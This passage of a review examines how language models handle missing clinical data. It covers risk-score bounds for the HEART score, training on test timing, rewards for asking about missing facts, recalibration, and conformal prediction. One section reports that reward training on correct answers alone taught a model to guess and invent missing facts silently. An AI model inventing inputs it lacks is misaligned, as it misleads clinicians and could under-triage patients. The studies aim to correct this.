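A developer can handle missing tests in ordinary code instead of asking a model to reason about them. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) uses the language model only to read the patient's note. The model labels each finding that a clinical risk score needs as present, absent or unknown, and quotes the supporting words. If the quotation does not appear in the note, the code treats the finding as unknown. The code then computes every score that is still possible.

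### Bounds on a risk score

The HEART score for patients with chest pain gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items, including troponin. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk. The table shows what the code does when only troponin is unknown.

| Points from the other four items | Possible totals | Possible risk | Ask for troponin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0–3 | Low | No |
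| 2 or 3 | 2–5 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 or 6 | 5–8 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | 7–10 | High | No |

When several items are unknown, the code prompts for one at a time and recomputes the range after each answer. A patient with 1 documented point and no troponin or electrocardiogram result could have a total of 1 to 5. If troponin is normal, the range shrinks to 1 to 3, and the electrocardiogram can no longer change the category.

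Vera Zúñiga tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases covering six risk scores and similar formulas. He left each input out of the note with 30% probability and selected cases so that half of the notes did not contain enough information to determine the category. A simulated clinician answered the questions. In one condition, the clinician failed to answer 10% of questions and answered 5% wrongly.

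The code used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to read the notes. For comparison, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent handled the whole task. It read the note, asked questions, and decided when to answer, and it could run the calculator.

| | Ask for every missing input | Score bounds | Opus 5.5 agent | Treat missing as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
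| Questions that could not change the category | 48.1% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Risk category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Correct category, noisy clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early, noisy clinician | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 38.7% |

Using the bounds was as accurate as asking for everything and took about half as many questions. Almost all the errors from treating missing findings as normal were in the dangerous direction. That approach had the highest accuracy with the noisy clinician only because it rarely asked anything and the scoring counts a refusal to answer as an error.

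The agent did nearly as well as the code when the clinician was reliable. On notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, it got 99.8% correct, compared with 98.6% for the code. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) found that language models fail to recognize when incomplete data already determine a score's category, even if they can explain the score correctly. The Opus agent seldom had this problem, perhaps because it could run the calculator.

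Treating a missing finding as normal is an extreme version of the directional instruction. These cases were unfavorable to it because Vera Zúñiga removed inputs without regard to their values, so a missing finding was not a sign of good health. In a hospital where doctors skip tests for patients who look well, the same rule would lead to fewer dangerous errors. The bounds would not improve there, because they allow for every possible value, however unlikely.

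He also applied the method to 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and only 13% did for the HEART score. Treating missing findings as normal matched the benchmark's category in 69% of the reports. That figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark's labels also treat unmentioned findings as absent. If the model had read every report correctly, this rule should have matched nearly all the labels, so many of the mismatches probably come from how the model read the reports.

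Vera Zúñiga measured calibration only for the model's confidence in what it had read. Haiku's ECE on this measure was 0.014 before correction and 0.002 after. For the risk categories, he measured accuracy. The method does not give a probability of death, and bounds alone could not provide one. In the earlier lactate example, bounds of 5% and 40% would show that the test result could change whether doctors start a treatment given at, say, 20% risk, but they would not show whether to forecast 12% or 7%.

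### Training on the timing of tests

A model can learn from outcome data what doctors' testing habits indicate about patients. In *MILM*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on records from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. The records came from MIMIC-IV and from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. Each entry contains a time, the name of a test or note, and its value or text.

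Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers removed all the values, so the model had to predict the outcome from which tests doctors had ordered and when. In the second, they put the values back. Both stages rewarded the model for giving a high probability to the letter for the correct outcome, such as A for survival and B for death. The table shows AUROC for predicting deaths in hospital.

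| Version of Qwen3 4B | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.698 | 0.645 |
| Trained on complete records only | 0.808 | 0.711 |
| Trained in two stages | 0.813 | 0.725 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary training on complete records. The extra stage improved results by only about as much as they varied between training runs, although it helped at least slightly in all eight published comparisons.

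An evaluation on records without any values shows more clearly what the first stage taught the model. On such records from eICU, the untrained model ranked patients worse than chance, which suggests that it misunderstood what frequent testing means. The prompt for these records resembles the open-ended instruction because it also tells the model to consider what the choice and timing of tests might signal, but it leaves no room for written reasoning. After the first stage, the model predicted substantially better from the same information.

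Chung and colleagues also compared two ways of handling ordered tests whose results had not arrived: deleting the entries, or keeping them without a value, much like a missingness marker. Keeping them raised the two-stage model's AUROC for predicting deaths from 0.795 to 0.803 but lowered the untrained model's from 0.683 to 0.674. The differences are small, but they fit the Columbia finding that markers alone do little for a model that has not learned what they mean. For length of stay, keeping the entries made even the two-stage model's predictions slightly worse.

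The MIMIC-IV sample includes only patients with at least 64 laboratory measurements in the first day, so it leaves out those whose missing measurements would be most reassuring. The study also does not establish whether the model would work in a hospital with different testing habits.

The reported results measure only ranking, so the effect on calibration is unknown. The training objective is in practice the log loss of the outcome, which rewards accurate probabilities, but repeated training on about 2,400 patients can make a model overconfident.

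### Rewarding a model for asking

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and receives a reward for each. They made 120,000 training problems by taking solvable problems, mostly in mathematics, and removing or making vague a fact needed to solve them. The table shows their rewards, with invented responses to the question of how far a train travels in three hours.

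| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "How fast is the train?" | 1.0 |
| Answers conditionally | "Three times its hourly speed" | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | "The question doesn't give enough information" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | "If it goes 80 km/h, 240 km" | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | "240 km" | −1.0 |

They then scored models on 274 new problems with missing facts, giving higher scores for better behavior. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B scored 22.8. Rewarding it only for correct answers to complete problems lowered the score to 8.7, so this common kind of training seems to have taught it to guess. Training that also rewarded "I don't know" raised the score to 48.7, and the graded rewards raised it to 51.7. When the model was only prompted to express its uncertainty, without such training, it scored 9.6.

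The prompt, which performed poorly, is this study's closest test of an instruction about missing information, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might do more. Their method's lead over the "I don't know" training also appeared with two other models. The lead is partly due to the benchmark, which sorts responses into the same categories as the rewards and scores the same ones higher. Their method's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was slightly lower, at 91.5% compared with 93.9% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

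Tong and colleagues measured how the models responded, but did not measure the calibration of probabilities. Their rewards would also need changes for hospital forecasts. The train's distance can't be determined without its speed, but a forecaster can still state a useful risk for a patient without a lactate result, and declining to answer would withhold that estimate. A conditional answer, with one risk for a high lactate and another for a normal one, would help a doctor decide whether to order the test.

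### Correcting the probabilities afterward

Recalibration leaves the model and the prompt alone and corrects the numbers that come out. It needs a set of labeled cases, meaning past patients with both a forecast and a known outcome. The most common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to these cases and converts each forecast p into

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)))

For the forecaster in the first example, a = 1 and b = −0.98 turn the stated risks of 40% and 10% into the observed 20% and 4%. AUROC does not change as long as a is positive.

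Direct comparisons favor recalibration over prompting. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested how well eight models' confidence matched the correctness of their answers to questions about medical images. No type of prompt improved calibration consistently across the methods they tried, and step-by-step reasoning offered little or no benefit. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of verbalized confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042, while the best type of prompt reached only 0.356.

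Recalibration needs few labels. Lee and colleagues cut the ECE of MedJev's death forecasts to about 0.03 with 50 labeled patients, and with 200 the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.064 across their yes-or-no outcomes. The result with 50 patients is weak evidence that so few are enough, because forecasting a 0% risk for everyone would also have had an ECE of about 0.03. Only about 2% of patients died, so a random sample of 50 contains one death on average and none about a third of the time.

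With enough labels, a hospital could train a conventional model instead. In the same study, one such model matched MedJev's ranking for long stays after training on about 200 patients. Matching it for readmissions took about 1,000 patients. For deaths, neither conventional model matched it with up to 1,000 patients.

Corrections can also fail to carry over between hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) recalibrated a specialized model's forecasts of death in intensive care. On MIMIC-IV, ECE fell from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015, but on eICU patients the same correction left the forecasts too extreme. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates whether a language model's answers are right. On unfamiliar subjects, correcting it with about 100 labels cut its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 but did not restore its ability to tell right answers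 from wrong ones.

Platt scaling also ignores missing data, because it treats two patients with the same forecast alike even if only one of them had a lactate test. A developer could add a third term, c × M, inside the inner parentheses, where M is 1 if the test is missing and 0 otherwise. This term has the same role as the markers in the Columbia group's logistic regression. In the earlier example, where 17% of tested patients and 7% of untested patients died, c would be about −1. The developer would fit c to the labeled cases, so nobody would have to guess in a prompt what a missing test means.

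None of these studies added a term for missing tests, but Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the model's answer depended on the image, and AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average. Each added term needs more labels, and a term for missing tests has the same weakness as the marker in Groenwold's simulation.

### Intervals that hold for each pattern of gaps

Conformal prediction also uses labeled cases, but it produces a range of plausible outcomes instead of a corrected probability. To predict patients' length of stay with 90% coverage, a developer takes 100 past patients and sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest. If the 91st error is four days, a forecast of six days becomes an interval from two to ten. As long as new patients resemble the old ones, on average at least 90% of such intervals will contain the true length of stay. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions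 as labeled cases to widen language models' intervals in this way.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) showed that average coverage can be high even when coverage is poor for patients with particular missing inputs. A model makes larger errors when an important input is missing, so an interval wide enough for most cases can be too narrow for those patients. In a simulation in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025), filling in missing inputs and then applying standard conformal prediction gave 90.6% coverage overall, but only 61.8% for the worst pattern of missing inputs.

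Fan and colleagues correct this by making the labeled cases resemble the new one. They fill in the missing inputs in the labeled cases, hide whichever inputs the new case lacks, and then weight or select the labeled cases to match other cases that lack the same inputs. With 100 labeled cases, coverage in the simulation was close to 90% for every pattern of missing inputs. The method requires a good estimate of how cases with different missing inputs differ, but it does not require data to be missing at random.

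These experiments measured coverage and interval width, not probability calibration, and Fan and colleagues did not use language models. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, conformal prediction gives a list of the outcomes that cannot be ruled out, not a probability of death. If 2.6% of patients die, listing only "survives" for every patient would be right for 97.4% of them, so the method could meet a 95% guarantee without identifying any patient at risk.
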